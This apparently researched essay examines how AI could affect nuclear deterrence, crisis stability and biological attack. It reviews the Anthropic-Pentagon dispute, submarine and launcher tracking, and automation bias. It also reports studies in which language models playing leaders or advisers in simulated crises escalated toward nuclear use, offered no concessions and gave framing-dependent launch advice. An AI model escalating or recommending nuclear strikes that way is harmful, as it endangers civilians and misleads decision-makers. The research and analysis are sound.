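For now, private companies write many of the rules that AI systems follow, and in 2026 this led to a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

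The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, and that the law, rather than a company, should determine what the armed forces may do. That objection is reasonable in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. It is less persuasive if the danger is a government that changes or ignores the law.

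Anthropic's two exceptions were also narrow. They did not cover surveillance of foreigners, and they did not stop the military from using Claude to help select targets in Iran, as long as a person approved each strike.

Companies may not know what their customers are doing, either. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had learned of the problem from journalists. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. A government that loses one supplier can often find another, and a government that runs a freely available model on its own computers does not need a supplier's permission.

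## Could AI undo nuclear deterrence or give one state a lasting lead?

People who fear a war over AI and people who expect deterrence to prevent one disagree mainly about whether AI could let a state attack a nuclear power without suffering retaliation. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI and law, argues that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, but that if AGI undermines deterrence, states will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back, whoever wins.

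Nuclear states protect their second-strike capability by spreading weapons among submarines, trucks, bombers and silos, though the mix differs between countries. An attacker could try to destroy the weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that all three have been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

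### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Pimpale expects a state with a large lead in AI to search for them from space. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and laser satellites might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine until the attack.

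Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why finding all of a rival's submarines would be difficult. The ocean is vast, and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies rely on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. Drones cannot stay at sea for long, and a rival could sabotage sensors near its coast or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single one could lose most of its cities.

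AI would also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that swarms of underwater drones could imitate submarines, adjusting their signals as they went. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon passes on a simpler idea of moving submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. Enemy ships and drones could not follow them there, although satellites would have a much smaller area to search.

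History gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which shows that a submarine force can stay vulnerable for years. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

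### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding trucks in satellite images, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects far more images than its analysts can examine. An attacker could destroy a launcher without knowing its exact position by bombarding the surrounding area. A truck travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres ten minutes after a sighting, but within only about 13 square kilometres after two minutes. Faster analysis would therefore let the attacker use far fewer warheads.

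The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, move them at night and build dummies. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites.

Experts have disagreed about this contest for years. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes workshops that RAND held in 2017. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track a rival's launchers. Another group, which included a leading expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed because an opponent can fool most systems that learn from data. Edward Geist later argued that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" (quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*).

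Fearon reports that Geist also makes a stronger claim, that combining so many incomplete sensor readings into a reliable picture may be mathematically beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Results of this kind usually concern perfect solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only good guesses. The case for deterrence does not depend on the stronger claim, since decoys and missing data would make even good guesses risky.

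### Disabling command systems

An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could keep the launch order from reaching them. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over a nuclear command system, but he thinks it could find software flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay one. Missiles fired on low trajectories from nearby submarines could arrive in about ten minutes, so even a short delay might matter. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems and the hardest to assess.

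In response, Fearon proposes disconnecting the systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. Any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Lalwani counts more than 150 parts in the American command system, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

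An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because the rival might discover the test and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. A test on a replica would be only as reliable as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### Missile defence and its cost

A near-perfect missile shield would let an attacker escape retaliation even if its first strike failed to destroy some of the enemy's weapons. Interceptors would have less than half an hour to tell warheads from decoys moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

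Pimpale's plan would keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the defender spends to stop each added missile with what the attacker spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage.

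That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts they will fall about tenfold. With a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys for much less.

Pimpale's evidence does not easily support even a tenfold fall in prices. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale points out that the remaining costs also include engineering, so larger savings are possible. For example, a star tracker, a camera that satellites use to work out which way they are facing, can sell for over $100,000 although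 its parts may cost only a few thousand. But nobody has yet shown such savings across a whole weapons programme.

A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, and notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. Such measures might preserve deterrence, but somebody might find, steal or accidentally set off a hidden bomb. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate would create new dangers.

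### The chance of destroying everything

Fearon's central objection is that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse realistically. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a country's 20 launchers. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require about a 99.5 per cent chance against each launcher. With 200 launchers and a 95 per cent chance against each, the chance of destroying them all would be less than one in 28,000.

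The outcomes might not be independent, however, because a single tracking system could be right or wrong about all the launchers together. Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with 99 per cent probability, and a 10 per cent chance of being fooled by decoys, in which case that probability falls to 59 per cent. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being hit overall (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59), but the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 74 per cent. If the system finds either every launcher or none, and each still has a 95 per cent chance of being hit, the chance of destroying all 20 is also 95 per cent.

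Shared errors also mean that more launchers survive a failed strike. If outcomes are independent, a failed strike usually leaves one or two. If decoys fool the tracking system, about eight survive, and if the system finds nothing, all 20 do. An attacker that had measured only its 95 per cent success rate could not tell which of these situations it was in.

Missile defence would help the attacker a great deal. If each launcher carried one missile and interceptors stopped 90 per cent of the surviving missiles, the chance that any given missile got through would be 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. The chance that none of the 20 got through would be about 90 per cent. The layers that Pimpale describes could therefore combine to give the attacker a high chance of escaping retaliation, even though no single layer could.

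*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would justify such a gamble. If the strike succeeds with probability π and retaliation would do damage *D*, the prize must be worth at least (1 − π)*D*/π, plus an allowance for the fixed cost of acting. With *D* set at 100, the same loss as in the earlier model of a nuclear crisis, the results are as follows:

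| Assumption about the 20 launchers | Chance of no retaliation | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 36% | 179 |
| Decoys may fool the tracking system | 74% | 36 |
| Independent outcomes, plus interceptors | 90% | 11 |
| The system finds all or none | 95% | 5 |

In that earlier model, a government fighting for its survival valued winning at 50. It would reject odds of 36 per cent but might accept 74 per cent. The formula assumes that waiting is safe, so a government that expected an attack might accept worse odds. The formula also treats every failure as equally bad, although one surviving missile would do much less damage than 20.

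Strategists disagree about how much that last difference matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think an attacker gains little by destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal, because the remaining weapons would still devastate the attacker's cities. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. AI that enabled a strike well short of perfect would seem more useful to a government that took the American view.

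A defender can protect itself against a single breakthrough by keeping several kinds of weapon. If submarines, trucks and bombers each required a separate method of attack, and each method had a 90 per cent chance of working, all three methods would work only about 73 per cent of the time. Adding more trucks would not help if one method could find them all.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI also applies to first strikes. A leader who trusted a faulty tracking system might start a war believing it would be safe, while one who feared a rival's tracking system might fire first in a crisis to avoid losing their own weapons. Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely and that mutual fear during a crisis is the greater risk.

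Geist and Lohn warn that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. A likely reason is that its owner may be tempted to rely on it while the rival still has weapons and a strong reason to fire them early.

Russia's behaviour shows that fear of a first strike can push a state towards more dangerous weapons even if its rival could not carry one out successfully. Geist and Lohn attribute Poseidon to Russia's worries about American missile defence and targeting. Similar worries led Russia to invest again in large silo-based missiles, which it may have to launch before an incoming attack lands.

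Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an assurance that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The Modern War Institute expects widespread deception to encourage arms races and more aggressive spying, but says that not knowing where the real weapons are may make leaders less tempted to strike first.

### Guessing what a superintelligence could do

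People who fear superintelligence can reply that these objections consider only known methods, and that a far more intelligent system might invent one that no human expert has imagined. Winter-Levy accepts that he cannot rule this out.

Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if AI is disconnected from the command system, someone can suppose that it brainwashes the operators. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but says nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He also thinks that unlimited powers would be a poor argument for racing to build AI, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere.

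He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, and it would lack the information to predict which way a general would attack if he decided by tossing a coin in private.

Fearon himself says these limits are loose, and they do not prove that every arsenal would survive. But an attacker needs good evidence that its method will work, and being unable to rule out success is not evidence of it. That uncertainty may still be enough to frighten a defender. Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives that estimate after listing counterarguments, including that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

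### How long a lead would last

A lead in AI would threaten deterrence only if it lasted long enough to produce weapons. Suppose a state needs four years to build satellites and interceptors, and its rival needs two years to respond after noticing the construction. A seven-month lead would achieve little unless AI made construction much faster.

Some preparations would be harder to notice. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would see thousands of new satellites or sensors, but might not see that AI had become better at analysing data the United States already collected. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI might find new ways to defeat strategic defences faster than states can modify them, which usually takes a very long time. AI could also help find countermeasures, but this would risk a destabilising arms race.

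Public evidence suggests that AI companies' leads over one another are short. Within four weeks in November and December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that it said led the field on important tests. All three companies are American, though, so these releases show little about the United States' lead over China.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. A few months earlier, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. These estimates depend on the tests used and cover only models that outsiders can examine, so they would understate the lead of an American company that had a much stronger system in private.

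Theft could shorten a lead. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A month later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from its model, Claude, and train their own models on them. Neither case involved stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A rival with the weights could run the model without training it, but IAPS notes that a shortage of chips might still prevent China from keeping up.

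All of this would change if AI sped up AI research enough to turn a lead of months into one worth years, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Rendall and colleagues see possible early signs of this speed-up in the use of coding agents. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May.

Even when AI writes most of the code, research speeds up less than fivefold, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If AI did half of all research work instantly, research would go at most twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do about 90 per cent of the work.

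In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Ben Rank and colleagues tested how well AI agents could do one part of AI development unaided. Each agent had ten hours on one powerful processor to turn a basic language model into a useful assistant. The best agent averaged about 23 per cent on the tests, compared with 51 per cent for the versions trained by the models' own developers. On one test, an agent did better than the developers' version. The experiment is several months old, and it did not measure how much agents speed up the people who use them.

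### Evidence that would change the argument

Fearon's case would look much weaker if a navy could follow a rival's quietest submarines through the open ocean for months, despite decoys. It would also be weaker if interceptors became cheaper than the missiles and decoys they had to stop. The most important sign that a lead would last would be a gap between American and Chinese AI that kept widening after one side had automated most of its research.

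The opposite findings would count against Pimpale's argument. If decoys regularly fooled the best AI in military exercises, or automated design offices still took a decade to produce a new weapon, a disarming strike would look even less likely. If the gap stayed at several months while AI did a growing share of the research, that would suggest that leads do not grow by themselves.

Governments would keep much of this secret, especially anything about submarines. Outsiders can track satellite launches, weapons prices and published AI models, but a navy that had learned to find its rival's submarines would have strong reason to hide it.

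## Do AI advisers and automated weapons make crises more dangerous?

Even if AI leaves every nuclear arsenal intact, it could help start a war that no government planned. Machines might act faster than people could intervene, leaders might trust faulty advice from an AI system, or false information might convince a government that it was under attack. Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms could soon kill a million people, but they see much more potential for a global catastrophe in the use of AI in and around nuclear forces.

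Karl Mueller responds to fears of accidental war by arguing that leaders still have to choose to fight after a mishap. That is reassuring only if they have time to choose and a reasonably accurate picture of what happened.

### Machines that act too fast to stop

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes automated self-defence, in which a machine responds to a threat by itself, from decision-support systems, which only advise. Underwater drones from two navies might react to each other in ways that neither navy intended, or a system might counterattack after a cyberattack. A machine would then have started the fighting, although leaders could still decide whether to continue it.

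Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes a less direct danger in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. If AI made conventional war much faster, leaders might fear losing before they could carefully decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicated an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire. Either policy would leave fewer chances to discover a mistake.

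Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Nuclear planners already assume that a conventional war may go badly and quickly. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and the US military has adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to test thoroughly. AI could even give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch, leaving leaders 22 minutes to decide. If AI cut the analysis to one minute, they would have 29. They would lose this benefit if their government used the faster system to justify launching its own weapons sooner.

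The Soviet Union came closer than most states to automating nuclear retaliation. According to most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that transmitted the launch order. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

Horowitz expects automation to be most tempting to the states that are least sure they could retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Better tracking of mobile launchers could therefore be dangerous even if it never made a disarming strike possible, because the threatened state might respond by giving machines more control. Dictators have another reason to automate, since a machine will not refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime.

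### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that it had shown only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few.

Some invented figures show why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a quiet night is one in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

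0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent

An officer who knew only that the system was wrong on one night in 1,000 might think the alarm was 99.9 per cent certain to be real. Even if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about nine in ten alarms on quiet nights would still be false. But officers would see fewer false alarms and might get out of the habit of doubting the system.

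In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that night might be 1 per cent, about 91 per cent of the original system's alarms would be real. An officer interpreting an alarm therefore has to consider the political situation as well as the system's reliability.

A second, independent source of warning would help a great deal. If ground radar also gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both systems would give false alarms on the same night only about once in a million nights. That protection would largely disappear if a single AI system interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, because one flaw could produce both errors.

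Horowitz points out that developers of AI for early warning would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. It might therefore fail in conditions that nobody had simulated. A government that trusted it completely might dismiss its watch officers, or keep them but find that they no longer questioned the machine.

Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not how often people would, because another officer in his place might have reported an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. But Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the report and decide to retaliate, and nobody knows what they would have done.

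### When people trust a machine too much

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, provide better evidence about people. Horowitz describes work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave people a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it didn't report, and they followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other instruments that were completely accurate.

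This matters for nuclear weapons because the machine in the experiment only gave advice. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not guarantee an independent check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft, and Horowitz blames misplaced confidence in the system meant to tell friend from foe.

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to pass through three stages. People trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Too little trust can also be dangerous, since officers might ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it, so training may help. The three stages are a conceptual model, however, and he acknowledges that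 the use of AI in nuclear forces has produced hardly any evidence yet.

Language models may be especially easy to trust. Erskine and Miller argue that because the models write like thoughtful people, leaders may assume that their advice comes from careful and even ethical reasoning. A leader could also use a model to avoid blame for a decision to go to war. These are predictions, as Erskine and Miller do not report an experiment with leaders. But the systems are already reaching armed forces. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply models for American national security work through other companies. OpenAI and its partner, the weapons company Anduril, promised "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations".

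### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in invented crises since 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of fictional nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study and reports that most of the models escalated. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

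Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

Later experiments give models one of two roles. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play national leaders. Jensen and colleagues had them advise a government, as did Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. The designs were as follows:

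| Study | Role | Models | Size | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Leader | GPT-4o-mini, then four others | 640 situations, 100 runs of each | Willingness to invade, from 0 to 100 |
| Payne | Leader | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Steps on a ladder of 30 actions |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Eight American and Chinese models | 151 scenarios, 380,560 answers | Share of answers favouring a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
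| Touchent | Adviser | Nine models | Three scenarios in four languages, 30 runs of each | Share of runs favouring a nuclear launch |

#### Models as leaders

Chupilkin tested which facts make a model favour war, using five scenarios that resemble real disputes, such as those over Iraq in 2003 and Taiwan today. He varied seven facts in each, including the odds of victory, public support and expected deaths. GPT-4o-mini's average score for favouring war was about 35 out of 100. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23. If these effects simply add up, the average score was about 59 when both were present and about 11 when neither was.

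Military deaths, economic damage, international condemnation and civilian deaths each lowered the score by much less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, but their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A government that switched models could therefore get very different advice about the same war.

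A closing window of opportunity, the motive for preventive war, affected GPT-4o-mini's answers in only two of the five scenarios. In every game between a rising and a declining power, Payne found arguments for acting before the window closed. But he had told the rising power in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again, which may explain much of the difference.

In Payne's games, both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model was told the change was accidental.

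Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games passed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The figure may overstate how often they were used, because his scale places a threat of strategic nuclear attack above the actual use of tactical weapons. All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, which the accident rule then raised to all-out war.

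The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. When Claude played against itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. This is evidence against the idea that two rival governments would be safer if both relied on the same AI.

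GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It was cautious in the four games with no time limit and lost them all, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest step in each game rose from 175, which meant nuclear posturing, to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The sample is small, and Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a safety test without time pressure could miss behaviour that would appear in a real crisis.

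#### Models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues found much less support for nuclear weapons in the models' answers. In 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. In a separate set of scenarios about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, nearly all answers were against it.

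In Touchent's study, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language, although it was among the models that almost never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Touchent's models advised a fictional nation whose leaders expected to win. A nuclear launch would destroy the opponent and end the game, with no possibility of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians. How often a model recommends nuclear use therefore depends heavily on how the question is set up.

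Even changes that should not matter, such as the language used, can alter the advice. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more strongly with human suffering, but he could not inspect the models' training data.

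Repeating a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another.

If a model's advice varies when it is asked the same question again, an official who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommends one, then show the president only that answer. If the model recommends a threat one time in five, the chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Consistent advice is not necessarily good advice, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

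The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of recommendations for North Korea favoured a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take those policies into account.

#### What the games can show

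These experiments are poor evidence of how likely an AI adviser is to push a real government into war. A model loses nothing if an imaginary city is destroyed, and it is often instructed to win. People might also behave more recklessly in a game than in office. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same scenarios, so their results cannot show whether the models are more warlike than human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with people is more useful on that point, but it is old and covers only one crisis.

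A model that plays a leader carries out its own decisions, whereas an adviser's recommendation matters only if somebody acts on it. People may reject an extreme suggestion more readily than a plausible mistake. The chatbot that misreported a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026 made a plausible mistake and did not recommend war. None of the four later experiments tested whether AI advice changes what human decision-makers do, a question Jensen and colleagues list for future research.

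The experiments are better evidence that doing well in one test is not enough reason to trust a model. Wording, language, deadlines and chance all changed the results, sometimes greatly. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users have set it up, with the same instructions, documents and tools. Their team includes researchers from Scale AI, which sells a language model for military planning, but they have published their scenarios and responses for others to check.

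### False information in a crisis

An enemy or a third party could try to fool the machines, the officials or the public. Horowitz mentions false signals that make a warning system report an attack, hacking, and the "poisoning" of an AI's training data. Faked evidence aimed at the public could make it harder for leaders to back down.

Fake news has already reached a minister in charge of a nuclear-armed military. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and that was enough to end the matter because the two countries were not in a crisis. During a war, officials might not believe a denial, even one made over a crisis hotline.

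Fakes can also fail in wartime. In March 2022 a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, he quickly denied it, and the soldiers kept fighting. Better fakes would be harder to spot by eye, but if a government has time, it can also check a video against data from its own sensors and reports from its diplomats.

AI advisers would give anyone trying to deceive a government another target. In Chupilkin's experiment, strong public support for war raised GPT-4o-mini's willingness to invade more than any other factor. Someone who flooded social media with fake calls for war might therefore influence an AI adviser that used those posts to measure public opinion, even if no minister read them. An adviser that relied on independent polls would be harder to manipulate in this way.

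### What governments have said about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024.

Israel and North Korea are not on the list. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes a public promise about them awkward. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

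A promise that a human will make the launch decision does not necessarily cover the information behind it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising a "human in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. But that human may be an officer with two minutes to check the output of a system that has never been wrong before. Other governments would struggle to verify even the promise about the launch decision, because they cannot inspect a rival's command system.

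## How far AI helps with biological attack, and what stands in the way

The view that small groups are the greater danger depends mostly on disease, because hardly anything else within their reach could kill millions. It also depends on AI supplying the skill that a sect like Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Researchers have started to test whether AI can do this, and both sides can cite the results.

### Why biology leads the list of concerns

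Unlike a bomb, which does most of its damage at once, an infectious disease can keep spreading after the attack. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the harm can still be far out of proportion to the attacker's resources. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. This is an extreme case because the Aztecs had no immunity and no vaccine.

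Biological knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it can be used for medicine or weapons. A company that removed biology from its AI models would make them useless to people developing vaccines and cancer drugs.

Biological attacks have nevertheless been very rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both fear that AI will give the few who do the skill they lack.

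Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, sees a large difference between typing a question and getting a complete answer from AI, and having to find the pieces oneself, probably without success. He disagrees with sceptics who used to say that a search engine offers the same information.

### Novices, trained groups and states

How much AI helps depends on what the attacker can already do. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI is useful for research and planning, but that most of the later work is physical and takes years of practice. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of success at each of seven steps would complete all seven less than 1 per cent of the time.

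The same reasoning is less reassuring about trained groups. Suppose a skilled team has a 95 per cent chance at five of the steps and a 50 per cent chance at the other two, and so succeeds about 19 per cent of the time. If AI raised its chance at the two difficult steps to 75 per cent, it would succeed about 44 per cent of the time. The same help would raise a novice's chance from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. Both chances grow by a factor of 2.25, but the team gains about 24 percentage points and the novice gains about one. But there are far more novices than skilled teams, so the overall danger also depends on how many of each would try.

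*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people who have studied some biology at university may also benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

States already have laboratories, money and staff, and some built biological weapons long before AI. AI would mainly offer them speed and new designs. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes two recent examples from peaceful research. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Earlier that year, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein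 from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

The two experiments suggest that a well-equipped organisation could go through more designs and tests with AI than before. Neither shows that AI could design a disease dangerous to people. Fearon's reasons for worrying slightly less about governments would still apply.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

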